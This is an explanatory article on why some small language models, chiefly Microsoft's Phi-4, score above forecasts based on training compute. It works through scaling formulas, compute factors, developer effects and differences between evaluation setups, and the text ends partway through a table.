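# Why some small language models beat predictions based on training compute

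## Predicting benchmark scores from training compute

A large language model is a neural network that learns to write by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a large body of text. A model's size usually means its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train the model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). Models improve with compute along fairly regular curves, which researchers call scaling laws. Forecasters use these curves to predict scores on benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions developers use to compare models. Some small models score well above the forecast. Microsoft's Phi series is the best-known example, and certain Llama (Meta), Gemma (Google) and Nvidia models also do better than expected for their size or compute.

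A forecast based on a model's size can be quite different from one based on its training compute. Llama 2 70B has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, according to *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023). Phi-4 has 14 billion parameters and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens, according to *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024). Phi-4 is a fifth of the size but was trained on about five times as many tokens, so each model took about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOPs to train. Yet Phi-4 scores much higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (84.8% against 68.9%), and on MATH, a set of competition problems (80.4% against 13.5%).

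Phi-4 beats a model five times as large that was trained with the same amount of compute. A forecast based only on parameter counts would have Phi-4 losing by a wide margin, and one based on compute would have the two models tied. An explanation therefore has to account both for Phi-4 scoring far above the trend for its size and for its lead over a model with equal training compute.

Some of the gap comes from the way the developers ran the tests. Developers train a model in two stages. Pretraining teaches the network to predict text and produces a base model, which can continue a passage but follows instructions poorly. In post-training, the developers tune the base model on example answers and on judgements about which of two answers is better. The Llama 2 scores above are for the base model, which was given a few worked examples in each prompt. The Phi-4 scores are for the post-trained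 model, tested with a public set of prompts from OpenAI. Details of the test setup can change a score considerably. Abdin and colleagues measured a later Llama model, Llama 3.3 70B, at 66.3% on MATH, where Meta reports 77%, and they suspect that a strict rule about answer format caused the difference. An effect of that size would matter for the 16-point gap on MMLU. It is small compared with the 67-point gap on MATH, though post-training may well have contributed there too.

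Five benchmarks often come up in arguments about small models. The table gives the scores the two developers reported, in per cent. A dash means their reports have no comparable figure.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Llama 2 70B (base) | Phi-4 (post-trained) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Answer four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from school to professional level | 68.9 | 84.8 |
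| MMLU-Pro | Answer harder questions of the same kind, with up to ten options and more reasoning | – | 70.4 |
| GSM8K | Solve grade-school word problems and give a number | 56.8 | – |
| MATH | Solve problems from high-school mathematics competitions | 13.5 | 80.4 |
| HumanEval | Write short Python functions that must pass automatic tests | 29.9 | 82.6 |

### From parameters and tokens to compute

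Developers rarely publish a count of the operations they used. Forecasters estimate it instead:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The factor of 6 comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020). The forward pass, which produces the prediction, takes two operations per parameter for each token, one to multiply by the parameter and one to add the result to a running sum. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change to improve the prediction, takes about four more, for a total of about six. For Phi-4 the estimate is 6 × (14 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10¹²), or 8.4 × 10²³, and the estimate for Llama 2 70B is the same.

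The formula is approximate. Kaplan and colleagues left out the compute that grows with the length of the passage the model is reading, because it is small when the network is wide compared with that length. They also left out the embedding parameters, the table that converts tokens into lists of numbers. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) repeats a warning from earlier work that leaving out these parameters can bias estimates for small models, where they make up a larger share of the total. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a test suite for methods of fitting scaling laws, still derives the factor in the same way.

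Post-training hardly affects the total. Phi-4's supervised fine-tuning, the stage that trained it on example answers, used around 8 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the pretraining text. D includes every pass over repeated text. Phi-4's training text included about 290 billion distinct tokens of synthetic data, meaning text written by another language model, and the training run went over them nearly 14 times. The 6ND formula leaves out the compute used to create the training text. That compute is zero for most web text, but it could be substantial for a model whose developers had a large language model write much of its training text.

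Because the formula multiplies N by D, a developer can use the same amount of compute to train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) showed early on how much this choice matters. It predicted that the best model for the compute used to train the large model Gopher would be four times smaller and train on four times as many tokens. The researchers then built such a model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and it outperformed Gopher. Chinchilla looks like an anomaly on a chart of scores against size, but on a chart of scores against compute it sits directly above Gopher because it scored higher with the same compute.

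The Chinchilla work produced a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this rule only minimises training loss (the model's error in predicting text) for a fixed training budget. Many developers deliberately use far more tokens per parameter because a small model is cheaper to run after training. Llama 2 70B was trained on about 29 tokens per parameter, and Phi-4 on about 700.

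Base models that took the same tests show the difference between the size trend and the compute trend more cleanly than Phi-4 does. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected scores and compute estimates for dozens of them:

| Base model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOPs) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 0.84 × 10²³ | 43.8% |
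| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 66.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 69.8% |

On MMLU, Llama 3 8B beats a model of nearly the same size by almost 23 points. It scores 3 points below Llama 2 70B, which had slightly more training compute, and this is about where a forecast from compute would put it. Compute therefore accounts for nearly all of the MMLU gap that size leaves unexplained. It accounts for less of the gap on HumanEval, where Llama 3 8B scores 38.4% and Llama 2 70B only 29.9%. For Phi-4, compute leaves a large gap unexplained on every benchmark it shares with Llama 2 70B.

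### Why scores follow an S-curve

A benchmark score cannot fall below 0% or rise above 100%, so it cannot follow a straight line in compute forever. Scores plotted against the logarithm of compute tend to form an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes the same shape for compute spent on a later stage of training. One way to think of it is that a benchmark mixes easy and hard questions. A weak model can answer only a few, a better one improves quickly as it becomes able to answer most of them, and a strong one has only the hardest left to get right.

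The log-odds, or logit, straightens the S into a line. For a score y between 0 and 1,

logit(y) = ln( y / (1 − y) ) = a + b × log₁₀(C)

The constant a sets the height of the line, and b is the rise in log-odds for each tenfold increase in compute. On a multiple-choice test, the forecaster first has to correct for guessing, since random answers are right on a quarter of four-option questions on average. If the guessing rate is g, a raw score s becomes (s − g) / (1 − g), so 40% on a four-option test becomes 20%.

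Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, fitted a line of this kind to the MMLU-Pro scores of 809 models from late 2022 to early 2025. They left out reasoning models because training compute doesn't include the compute these models use to write long chains of working before they answer. Their estimate of b is 0.79, so ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2. That raises a score from 20% to 35%, or from 50% to 69%, but only from 90% to 95%.

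Predictions from training compute are least reliable when they are based on models that score near zero. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) uses Delphi, a series of base models that share one training recipe and differ in compute. On GSM8K, the Delphi models score close to zero until about 10²² FLOPs, so the scores below that point have no slope to extrapolate. A standard curve fitted to the models up to 10²⁰ FLOPs underestimated the 10²³ model's score of 25.9% by 13 points. A small model can therefore beat a forecast simply because the forecaster fitted the curve to near-zero scores.

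*Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the traditional method as two steps, from compute to loss and then from loss to benchmark score. A model can therefore beat its forecast by predicting text unusually well for its compute or by answering more questions correctly than expected for its loss. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) instead fits accuracy directly to compute with a power law. The fit used training runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs and excluded scores less than 5 points above chance. It predicted accuracy for runs up to 6.7 times larger with an average error below 3 points.

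That accuracy is good, but it comes from controlled training runs. Compute predicts scores much less accurately across developers. In the sample of Mertens and colleagues, it accounts for only about a third of the variation in scores. A Phi or Gemma model's score is therefore probably hard to forecast mainly because of how its developers trained it, and the choice of curve matters rather little.

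### Residuals and compute factors

A model's residual r is its actual score minus the predicted one, in log-odds:

r = logit(y) − ( a + b × log₁₀(C) )

Log-odds make residuals comparable along the curve, but few people have a feel for them. A compute factor says the same thing in more familiar units: how many times more compute would a model exactly on the trend need to reach this score? Call the multiple M. An on-trend model with compute M × C has log-odds of a + b × log₁₀(M × C), which equals a + b × log₁₀(C) + b × log₁₀(M). Setting this equal to logit(y) leaves r = b × log₁₀(M), and so

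M = 10^(r/b)

A hypothetical model scores 55% on a benchmark where b is 0.8 and the trend predicts 40%. In log-odds, the score is 0.20 and the prediction is −0.41, so the residual is 0.61. M is therefore 10^(0.61/0.8), or about 5.7, which means a model on the trend would have needed that many times as much compute to score 55%.

The slope appears in an exponent, so compute factors depend heavily on it. When Mertens and colleagues split the models of major developers at the median of training compute, they found a slope of 1.10 in the lower half and 0.47 in the upper half. The invented model's 15 points would correspond to a compute factor of 3.6 with the steeper slope and 20 with the shallower one. Small score differences near the ceiling also imply large compute factors. With a slope of 0.8, going from 95% to 97% implies a factor of 4.6, and a quirk in how someone ran the test could easily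 produce those two points.

A residual also depends on which models define the trend and how old they are. Training methods improve across the field, so a new model will usually beat a trend fitted to old ones. Mertens and colleagues allow for this by fitting a separate constant for each period. They estimate that models from the period up to September 2023 would have needed 7.5 times as much compute to reach the same score as models from late 2024 and early 2025. Llama 2 70B belongs to the earlier period, and Phi-4, released seventeen months after it, belongs to the later one. Some of Phi-4's lead therefore comes from general progress that any competent developer would have shared.

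Their regression also includes a constant for each developer. This developer effect measures how far a company's models typically score above or below the common trend, and the same formula converts it into a compute factor. They define the residual as what remains after the developer effect, so a company whose models all do equally well for their compute can have a large developer effect and residuals of zero. Here, a residual means the whole distance from the common trend, including the developer effect.

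### Capability dimensions and family efficiency

A forecaster who compares models from many developers faces an awkward fact: each family of models seems to have its own line. Ruan and colleagues proposed a way to put them all on one scale. They suppose that a short list of underlying capabilities determines a model's performance on every benchmark. In slightly simplified notation, for a model m in a family f, their observational scaling law has three parts:

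Sₘ ≈ θ_f × log(Cₘ) + ν_f

Bᵢ,ₘ ≈ γᵢ · Sₘ

logit(yₘ) ≈ β · Sₘ + α

Sₘ is the list of capabilities, Bᵢ,ₘ is the model's result on the i-th standard benchmark, and yₘ is its score on the new task being predicted. The other symbols are constants to fit. Only the line that contains compute has constants with a subscript f, the starting level ν_f and the rate θ_f. Families may therefore differ in how efficiently they turn compute into capability, but two models with equal capabilities should do equally well on any task, even if they come from different families.

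To test the idea, Ruan and colleagues gathered results on eight benchmarks for 77 base models from 21 families. They then ran a principal component analysis, which finds the few weighted combinations of scores that capture most of the differences between models. Three combinations captured about 97% of the variance, and the first alone captured nearly 80%. The first is roughly a weighted average of all the benchmark scores, the second gives more weight to mathematics and code, and the third mostly reflects programming. Within a family trained with one recipe, the first combination rises almost linearly with the logarithm of compute (R² above 0.9).

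They then fitted the law to the 47 models with no more compute than Llama 2 7B and used it to predict how the 30 stronger ones would perform. On tasks such as unscrambling words and multiplying two-digit numbers, capabilities gave much better predictions than training compute did. A model's scores on other benchmarks already reflect how efficient its training was, which helps explain the result. Because the method relies on those scores, it needs a finished model to test, whereas a forecast from compute needs only a training plan.

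The same equations give a measure close to the compute factor. Ruan and colleagues ask how much compute a model in a reference family, Llama 2, would have needed to match a given model. If P = β · S + α is the model's predicted log-odds on a task, and P rises in the Llama 2 family as w × log(C) + k, then the equivalent compute C* satisfies

log(C*) = (P − k) / w

The model's compute factor relative to Llama 2 is C* divided by the compute the model used. If the family's rate θ_f differs from Llama 2's, this factor changes with scale, so a single number for a whole family is an approximation.

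Most models in Ruan and colleagues' data follow a common pattern, and Phi is the obvious exception. The early Phi-1.5 matches Llama 2 7B on MMLU, at about 44%, with roughly a seventieth of the compute. The researchers think this is probably because the estimate leaves out the compute used to generate Phi's training text with another model, but this is a guess they did not test. They also note that their method does not account for benchmark questions leaking into training data.

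More generally, the family constants, like the developer effects of Mertens and colleagues, measure an advantage without explaining it. Mertens and colleagues say that a developer effect may reflect fine-tuning methods, high-quality datasets, teacher models or good engineering, and their regression doesn't separate these. The constant for Phi would be the same whether its developers had found a much better way to teach mathematics or the test answers had leaked into the training text.

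### Five candidate explanations

Researchers have proposed five main reasons why a small model might beat its forecast, and several can hold for the same model at once.

- Long training gives a small model many tokens per parameter, so that its compute is much larger than its size suggests.
- Better data, whether carefully filtered web pages or synthetic text, may let a model learn more from each token and so from each unit of compute.
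- A larger teacher model can pass on some of its ability when developers train the small model on its outputs (distillation), and 6ND does not include the compute that went into the teacher.
- Practice on the test format, through training on tasks that resemble a benchmark's, can raise the score even if the model has never seen the benchmark's questions.
- Leaked test questions, or close paraphrases of them, may be in the training data (contamination), in which case the model can recall answers that it could not have worked out.

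## How far small models sit above the compute trend

Mertens and colleagues provide the most detailed measure of the gap, using the developer effects in their regression. They estimate that a typical small developer would need 60.5 times as much compute as Microsoft to reach the same MMLU-Pro score. Meta would need about 13 times as much compute as Microsoft, and Nvidia would need the same amount. Microsoft's own score for Phi-4 implies a compute factor of about 700 over small developers, while the model's score on a public leaderboard implies a factor of 66.

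### What the regression explains

With the fitted numbers filled in, the regression is

logit(y) = −21.10 + 0.789 × log₁₀(C) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

where y is the MMLU-Pro score after the correction for guessing. The period effect is zero for models from the last quarter of 2022 to September 2023, 0.702 for models from then until June 2024, and 0.692 for models from July 2024 to March 2025. All of the estimated progress shared across the field therefore came between the first period and the second. When Mertens and colleagues keep only major developers, the last period's effect falls to 0.307, with a standard error of 0.230. That is a compute factor of 2.2 instead of 7.5, and it could be zero.

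Ten companies each have their own developer effect. The other developers fall into three groups by their models' average compute, and the group with the lowest average is the baseline, with an effect of zero. A model's residual is its developer effect plus a remainder specific to that model.

Mertens and colleagues estimate each factor's contribution with a Shapley decomposition, which adds the factors to the regression in every possible order and averages how much each one improves the fit.

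| Share of the variation in scores | All developers (809 models) | Major developers (122 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 32% | 45% |
| Developer | 18% | 14% |
| Shared progress over time | 3% | 5% |
| Unexplained | 47% | 36% |

When the major developers' models are split by compute, the developer's share reaches 34% in one half of the sample, partly because compute varies less within each half. Knowing the developer helps a forecaster, but much of the variation is between models that the regression cannot tell apart by developer, date or compute.

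The shares barely changed when Mertens and colleagues used either of two lopsided versions of the S-curve, separate constants for each quarter, or a smooth time trend. They also found no significant change in the compute slope over time. The results depend much more on which developers are included in the comparison.

### Microsoft's lead depends on the baseline

Microsoft's effect is 1.407 and Meta's is 0.535. As a compute factor, the difference is

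10^((1.407 − 0.535) / 0.789) = 10^1.105 ≈ 13

The table repeats this sum for every company with its own effect.

| Developer | Effect (standard error) | Compute factor over small developers | Microsoft's factor over this developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.412 (0.070) | 61 | 1.0 |
| Microsoft | 1.407 (0.086) | 60.5 | – |
| 01-AI | 1.071 (0.159) | 23 | 2.7 |
| xAI | 0.890 (0.745) | 13 | 4.5 |
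| OpenAI | 0.805 (0.692) | 10 | 5.8 |
| Anthropic | 0.740 (0.663) | 8.7 | 7.0 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 0.667 (0.198) | 7.0 | 8.7 |
| Google | 0.627 (0.198) | 6.2 | 9.7 |
| Meta | 0.535 (0.278) | 4.8 | 13 |
| DeepSeek | 0.282 (0.224) | 2.3 | 27 |

The factor of 60.5 is so large partly because the baseline is weak. Many of the small developers in it are non-profits, and most of the ten companies qualified for their own effect only if at least one of their models scored above 30% after the correction for guessing, which tends to leave weaker developers in the baseline. Comparing Phi with Meta, Google or Qwen is a better test of whether it is unusual among well-funded laboratories, and gives a factor of around 10.

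Microsoft's lead over Meta is fairly stable across samples: 17-fold in the regression on major developers only, 37-fold in the half of that sample with less compute, and 10-fold in the half with more. Nvidia's estimate is much less stable. It matches Microsoft's in the full sample, but in the higher-compute half it is at least 2 log-odds below every other major developer's. Taken literally, that result would make Meta more than 20,000 times as efficient as Nvidia. A few unusual models are a more likely explanation, and they are also a reason not to rely on Nvidia's figure of 61.

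The standard errors for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are so large that their effects could be zero. Microsoft's small standard error is probably an underestimate, because the calculation treats each developer as a single cluster and only one cluster provides data on Microsoft. The slope adds more uncertainty. If Microsoft's effect stays at 1.407 and the slope moves by up to one standard error (0.192) either way, the estimate of 60.5 could range from 27 to about 230.

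DeepSeek probably ranks last because of how Mertens and colleagues count compute. DeepSeek V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Mertens and colleagues list its compute as 10^25.8 FLOPs, which is what 6ND gives for all 671 billion parameters. Counting only the active parameters gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, or about one-eighteenth as much. Microsoft's 27-fold lead over DeepSeek is therefore probably much too high.

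### The spread within a single company

Developer effects are averages, and individual models vary widely around them. Among models from the ten main developers, one at the 90th percentile of the residuals gets 41 times as much from its compute as one at the 10th percentile, even after the regression accounts for developer and release period. This gap is about 1.3 on the log-odds scale, which is roughly the difference between scores of 30% and 60% and almost as large as Microsoft's developer effect.

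On MATH Level 5, the hardest tier of the MATH benchmark, the same gap is 186-fold. Shared progress is also larger there, at 11-fold instead of 7.5-fold. Mertens and colleagues suggest that some developers targeted mathematics, which fits these results. They could have done so by training models to be better at mathematics in general or by training them for the test.

Some of the 41-fold spread comes from fine-tuning rather than from how efficiently a company pretrains its models. Mertens and colleagues generally assign a fine-tuned model the token count of its base model. The two are then recorded as having the same compute, so any difference between their scores goes into the remainders. A forecaster who knows whether a model has had post-training, and what kind, should face a spread smaller than 41-fold.

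### Why compute dominates at the frontier

Compute explains far more of the progress among the highest-scoring models. After the correction for guessing, the top score rose from 30.2% in the first period, by Llama 2 70B, to 84.6% in the last, by OpenAI's GPT-4.5. That is a rise of 2.5 log-odds. The study estimates that GPT-4.5 used roughly 5,000 times as much compute, and 0.789 × log₁₀(5,000) is 2.9, so compute alone accounts for more than the whole rise. Shared progress adds 0.7 and OpenAI's larger developer effect adds 0.3. GPT-4.5's remainder subtracts 1.3, because the model is less efficient by OpenAI's standards than Llama 2 70B was by Meta's.

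Mertens and colleagues also calculate how much of each model's score comes from each term. Compute's share rises from 77% for Llama 2 70B to 88% for GPT-4.5, which is the basis for their claim that compute accounts for 80–90% of performance at the frontier.

At lower scores, Mertens and colleagues look for the smallest model that scores at least 15% after the correction. Google's Flan-UL2 was the first to pass that mark, with 10^23.1 FLOPs. By the end of the period, Nvidia's Minitron 4B had passed it with 10^21.4, a fiftieth as much, although that count leaves out the compute used to train the larger model from which Nvidia made it. The drop in compute should have lowered the score by 1.4 log-odds, but shared progress added 0.7 and the difference between the two developers' effects added 0.8, so the score rose slightly, from 16.6% to 18.0%. When they include small developers, compute falls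 nearly 8,000-fold instead of 50-fold.

The two findings are compatible. A developer effect of 1.4 is equivalent to slightly less than a 100-fold increase in compute. That is modest next to the nearly 10,000-fold increase in compute for the leading models, but it is decisive between models trained with similar amounts of compute, as small models like Phi are. Improvements may also be easier to find at small scale, where experiments take less compute. Mertens and colleagues did find that developers of larger models had lower compute factors on average, but the relationship was not statistically significant.

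The 80–90% figure is less certain than the result for small models because OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's compute, and the estimate used comes from the website LifeArchitect.ai. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 16 models whose compute figures came from that site, and they report that compute still dominates. But the top model in that version is DeepSeek V3, whose compute they calculated from all 671 billion parameters. They attribute 1.5 of its 1.8 log-odds lead over Llama 2 70B to compute. With the same slope but only the active parameters counted, compute would account for about 0.5.

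### Phi-4's residual, step by step

Phi-4's training compute of 8.4 × 10²³ FLOPs has a base-10 logarithm of 23.924. Microsoft released the model in December 2024, so it gets the last period's effect. For a small developer the prediction is

−21.10 + 0.789 × 23.924 + 0.692 = −1.53

which corresponds to a score of 0.18. Adding Microsoft's effect of 1.407 raises the log-odds to −0.13 and the predicted score to 0.47. Microsoft's developer effect alone thus takes the forecast from 18% to 47%.

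Microsoft reports 70.4%. Corrected for guessing among ten options, that is (0.704 − 0.1) / 0.9 = 0.67, or 0.71 in log-odds. The residual is the distance from −1.53 to 0.71:

r = 0.71 + 1.53 = 2.24

M = 10^(2.24 / 0.789) ≈ 700

By this estimate, a small developer on the trend would have needed about 700 times Phi-4's compute, or 6 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, to match Phi-4. Microsoft's developer effect accounts for 1.41 of the 2.24 gap. The other 0.84 is how far Phi-4 would exceed even Microsoft's usual standard, equivalent to a further factor of about 12 in compute.

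However, this calculation mixes scores from two kinds of test. Microsoft's 70.4% comes from simple-evals, OpenAI's public set of prompts and answer-extraction rules. Most of the scores in the regression come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, for which the company Hugging Face ran every model through the same tests until March 2025. *phi 4*, an online profile of the model, lists its leaderboard score on MMLU-Pro as 47.6. In *I Don't Understand This Model*, a discussion on Hugging Face's site, the user phil111 gives the score as 48 and calls it impossibly high for the model's size.

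Phi-4's MMLU-Pro score of 47.6 is already corrected for guessing, so it should go into the regression unchanged. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains that the leaderboard rescales its results so that random guessing earns zero points. The figures in a forum post, *Can't reproduce Open LLM Leaderboard v2 normalized scores*, match this rescaling. Llama 2 7B scored 18.61% on MMLU-Pro in the poster's own run and 9.57 on the leaderboard, and (18.61 − 10) / 0.9 = 9.57. Phi-4's raw score is about 53%, which is about 18 points below the one Microsoft reports.

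In log-odds, 0.476 is −0.10. The residual falls from 2.24 to 1.44, and the factor over small developers from 700 to 66. The table gives the result for three baselines.

| Whose trend line | Predicted score | Compute factor from Microsoft's score (0.67) | Compute factor from the leaderboard score (0.476) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small developers | 0.18 | 700 | 66 |
| Meta | 0.27 | 150 | 14 |
| Microsoft | 0.47 | 12 | 1.1 |

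The factor changes about 11-fold when the evaluation setup changes, whichever baseline the forecaster picks. The change in setup accounts for 0.81 of the original 2.24 log-odds, a little over a third, and Microsoft's developer effect accounts for nearly all the rest.

For the last entry in the table, Phi-4, the regression predicts 0.469 for a Microsoft model of its size and date, close to the actual 0.476. This match is probably less impressive than it looks, because Phi-4 was on the leaderboard before the sample closed and may well be among the 809 models, perhaps along with fine-tuned copies. If so, its own score helped to set the Microsoft effect used in the prediction. The match does suggest that Phi-4 is a typical Microsoft model, about as far above the trend as Microsoft's other models.

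The most useful number in the table is probably the 14, which is based on Meta's line and Phi-4's leaderboard score. It compares Phi-4 with another large laboratory's models on a test that most of the sample took in the same way. It is also less sensitive to the slope. It becomes 10 with the regression for the lower half of the major developers' models and 17 with the one for the upper half. The equivalent figure from Microsoft's own score ranges from about 50 to more than 900, because that score is further from the line.

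A direct comparison under simple-evals gives a similar estimate. Abdin and colleagues ran Llama 3.3 70B through the same prompts as Phi-4, and it scored 64.4% on MMLU-Pro. If Llama 3.3 70B trained on about 15 trillion tokens, as Llama 3 8B did, it used 7.5 times Phi-4's compute. Phi-4's lead of 6 points is equivalent to another factor of 2.3, for a total of about 17. This may overstate Phi-4's advantage, because the strict answer format may have lowered Llama's score, as it seems to have done on MATH. Still, comparisons using the same test put Phi-4's advantage over Meta's models between 10-fold and 20-fold.

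### Why the two setups disagree

A model's score depends partly on the test setup. Simple-evals gives no worked examples and requires answers in a set format, which favours models that learned to answer that way in post-training. The leaderboard gives five worked examples for MMLU-Pro. For the base version of Phi-4, Abdin and colleagues compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the answer options. The model doesn't write out any working under this method, so its score leaves out whatever it would gain from doing so.

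The Phi-4 Technical Report compares Phi-4 with its predecessor Phi-3, which also has 14 billion parameters, on MMLU-Pro. Phi-4 leads by 10.3 points when the models are tested by the probability method before post-training, and by 19.1 points when they are tested with simple-evals after post-training. The test setup and the stage of training both change, so their effects can't be separated. Together, though, they can nearly double one model's lead over another of the same size without any change in pretraining.

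Faults in the released files may also have lowered Phi-4's leaderboard score. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the model scored 5.9 on the leaderboard and 63.0 in Microsoft's report. Even phil111, who accuses Microsoft of training the model too narrowly for tests like MMLU, thinks something went wrong in that evaluation. Daniel and Michael Han (2025), in *Phi-4 Finetuning + Bug Fixes*, found that the files named the wrong token as the stop signal and that the conversation template added unrequested text. Their corrected copies matched or beat Microsoft's version on the leaderboard. The Hans make software for adapting models and were advertising their repairs, but the errors they describe are specific and easy to check. The factor of 66 may therefore be somewhat low, but the Hans give no corrected MMLU-Pro score with which to recalculate it.

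As with MMLU-Pro, scores on MATH Level 5 differ between sources. Phi-4 scores 31.6% on the leaderboard and 65% on the *Phi-4* page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models. The odds of a correct answer are four times as high in Epoch AI's test, even though it gives the model no worked examples and the leaderboard gives four. Mertens and colleagues took MATH scores for 11 models from Epoch AI and most of the others from the leaderboard, so some of the 186-fold spread on that benchmark could come from mixing the two sources.

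The correction for guessing adds a smaller error, mainly for weak models. In another Hugging Face discussion, *Normalization for MMLU-Pro doesn't make sense*, the user ekurtic pointed out that only 83% of the questions have ten options and the rest have between three and nine. Hugging Face's staff agreed and said they had kept the assumption of ten for consistency. If all the exceptions had three options, guessing would earn 14% instead of 10%. This extreme case changes Phi-4's log-odds by only about 0.1, but it would cut Llama 2 7B's corrected score from 9.6% to 5.4%, a drop of 0.6 log-odds, equivalent to a factor of 6 in compute. Small errors like this can tilt the lower end of the trend line that forecasters compare other models with.

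### What the sample leaves out

Many of the 809 models are versions of the same base models. Mertens and colleagues found token counts for 211 base models, which account for 770 leaderboard entries, an average of between three and four each. Versions of the same base model share most of their strengths and faults, so they are far from independent evidence. A popular base model with many versions also affects the estimate of its developer's effect more than one with few.

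Token counts are often incomplete even outside the secretive laboratories, because many developers say little about fine-tuning data. This omission is harmless, since adding the fine-tuning tokens made no difference to the results where both figures were available. Errors in the main token count matter more, but their effect is moderate. If a developer used twice as many tokens as recorded, the model's residual is too high by 0.24 log-odds and its compute factor is double what it should be. Errors of that size could reorder the middle of the table, but they could not create Microsoft's lead over Meta.

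Mertens and colleagues' sample ends in March 2025 and has no reasoning models. They left out ten, including OpenAI's o1. When they added these models back, the shares of variation stayed the same, but progress at the frontier depended less on training compute. Many newer small models are reasoning models, so a trend fitted to this sample will tend to underestimate them for a reason unrelated to their training data or size.

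*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses more recent data, with about 5,000 existing evaluations and 2,000 new ones covering models from 2022 to 2026 on six benchmarks. It estimates capability boundaries, the scores that the best models reach at a given level of compute. These boundaries can show whether a new small model is exceptional for its compute, but they do not measure a developer's average distance above a common trend, so they do not update the 60.5 for Microsoft or the 13-fold lead over Meta. Both of those figures describe models released by March 2025, and applying them to a later Phi model assumes that Microsoft's advantage has lasted.

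## The case that long training explains it

Researchers call training well past the Chinchilla ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter "overtraining". Overtraining a small model saves computation when the model is in use. At two operations per parameter, Phi-4 needs 28 billion operations to produce a token, while Llama 2 70B needs 140 billion. When a small model matches a larger one, the reason may be that it was trained on many more tokens per parameter.

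### How far developers go

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (2023) | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 290 | 0.84 × 10²³ |
| Llama 2 70B (2023) | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 29 | 8.4 × 10²³ |
| Phi-2 (2023) | 2.7 billion | 1.4 trillion | 520 | 0.23 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 | 7.2 × 10²³ |
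| Gemma 2 9B (2024) | 9 billion | 8 trillion | 890 | 4.3 × 10²³ |
| Phi-4 (2024) | 14 billion | 10 trillion | 710 | 8.4 × 10²³ |
| Gemma 3 12B (2025) | 12 billion | 12 trillion | 1,000 | 8.6 × 10²³ |
| Qwen3 8B (2025) | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 4,500 | 17 × 10²³ |
| Gemma 4 E2B (2026) | 2.3 billion | – | – | – |
| Gemma 4 12B (2026) | 12 billion | – | – | – |

Microsoft Research gave the Phi-2 figures when it released the model. The Gemma 2 token count comes from *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026). The Gemma 3 count comes from *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026), which adds that Google trained the model to imitate a larger teacher. Alibaba reports about 36 trillion training tokens for the Qwen3 family.

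Four of these models (Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Phi-4 and Gemma 3 12B) each took between 7.2 and 8.6 × 10²³ FLOPs to train. Llama 2 70B has almost nine times as many parameters as Llama 3 8B.

A forecaster can't do this calculation for the newest Gemma models. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists how many chips trained each model, but its account of pretraining gives no token count. The size of the smallest model, E2B, is also open to interpretation. It has about 5 billion parameters in total, but Google DeepMind counts only 2.3 billion as "effective" and excludes the rest, which are in embedding tables.

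### The Chinchilla loss formula

The Chinchilla researchers summarised their training runs in a formula that predicts a model's loss from its parameters N and training tokens D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because no model can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. Both shrink as N and D grow, with diminishing returns.

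The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For 14 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, as in Phi-4, they give

L = 1.69 + 0.144 + 0.094 ≈ 1.93

For 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, as in Llama 2 70B, they give

L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.148 ≈ 1.92

The small model loses more from its size, the large one loses more from its shorter training, and the totals come out almost equal.

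These constants are inaccurate because the fitting program stopped too early, as the Chinchilla researchers confirmed. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 for publication added to the error. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the results of 240 training runs from the colours of the points in one of the original graphs and fitted the formula again. Their constants, E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, fit the recovered data much better.

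| Constants | 14 billion parameters, 10 trillion tokens | 70 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, rounded | 1.928 | 1.921 | 0.007 |
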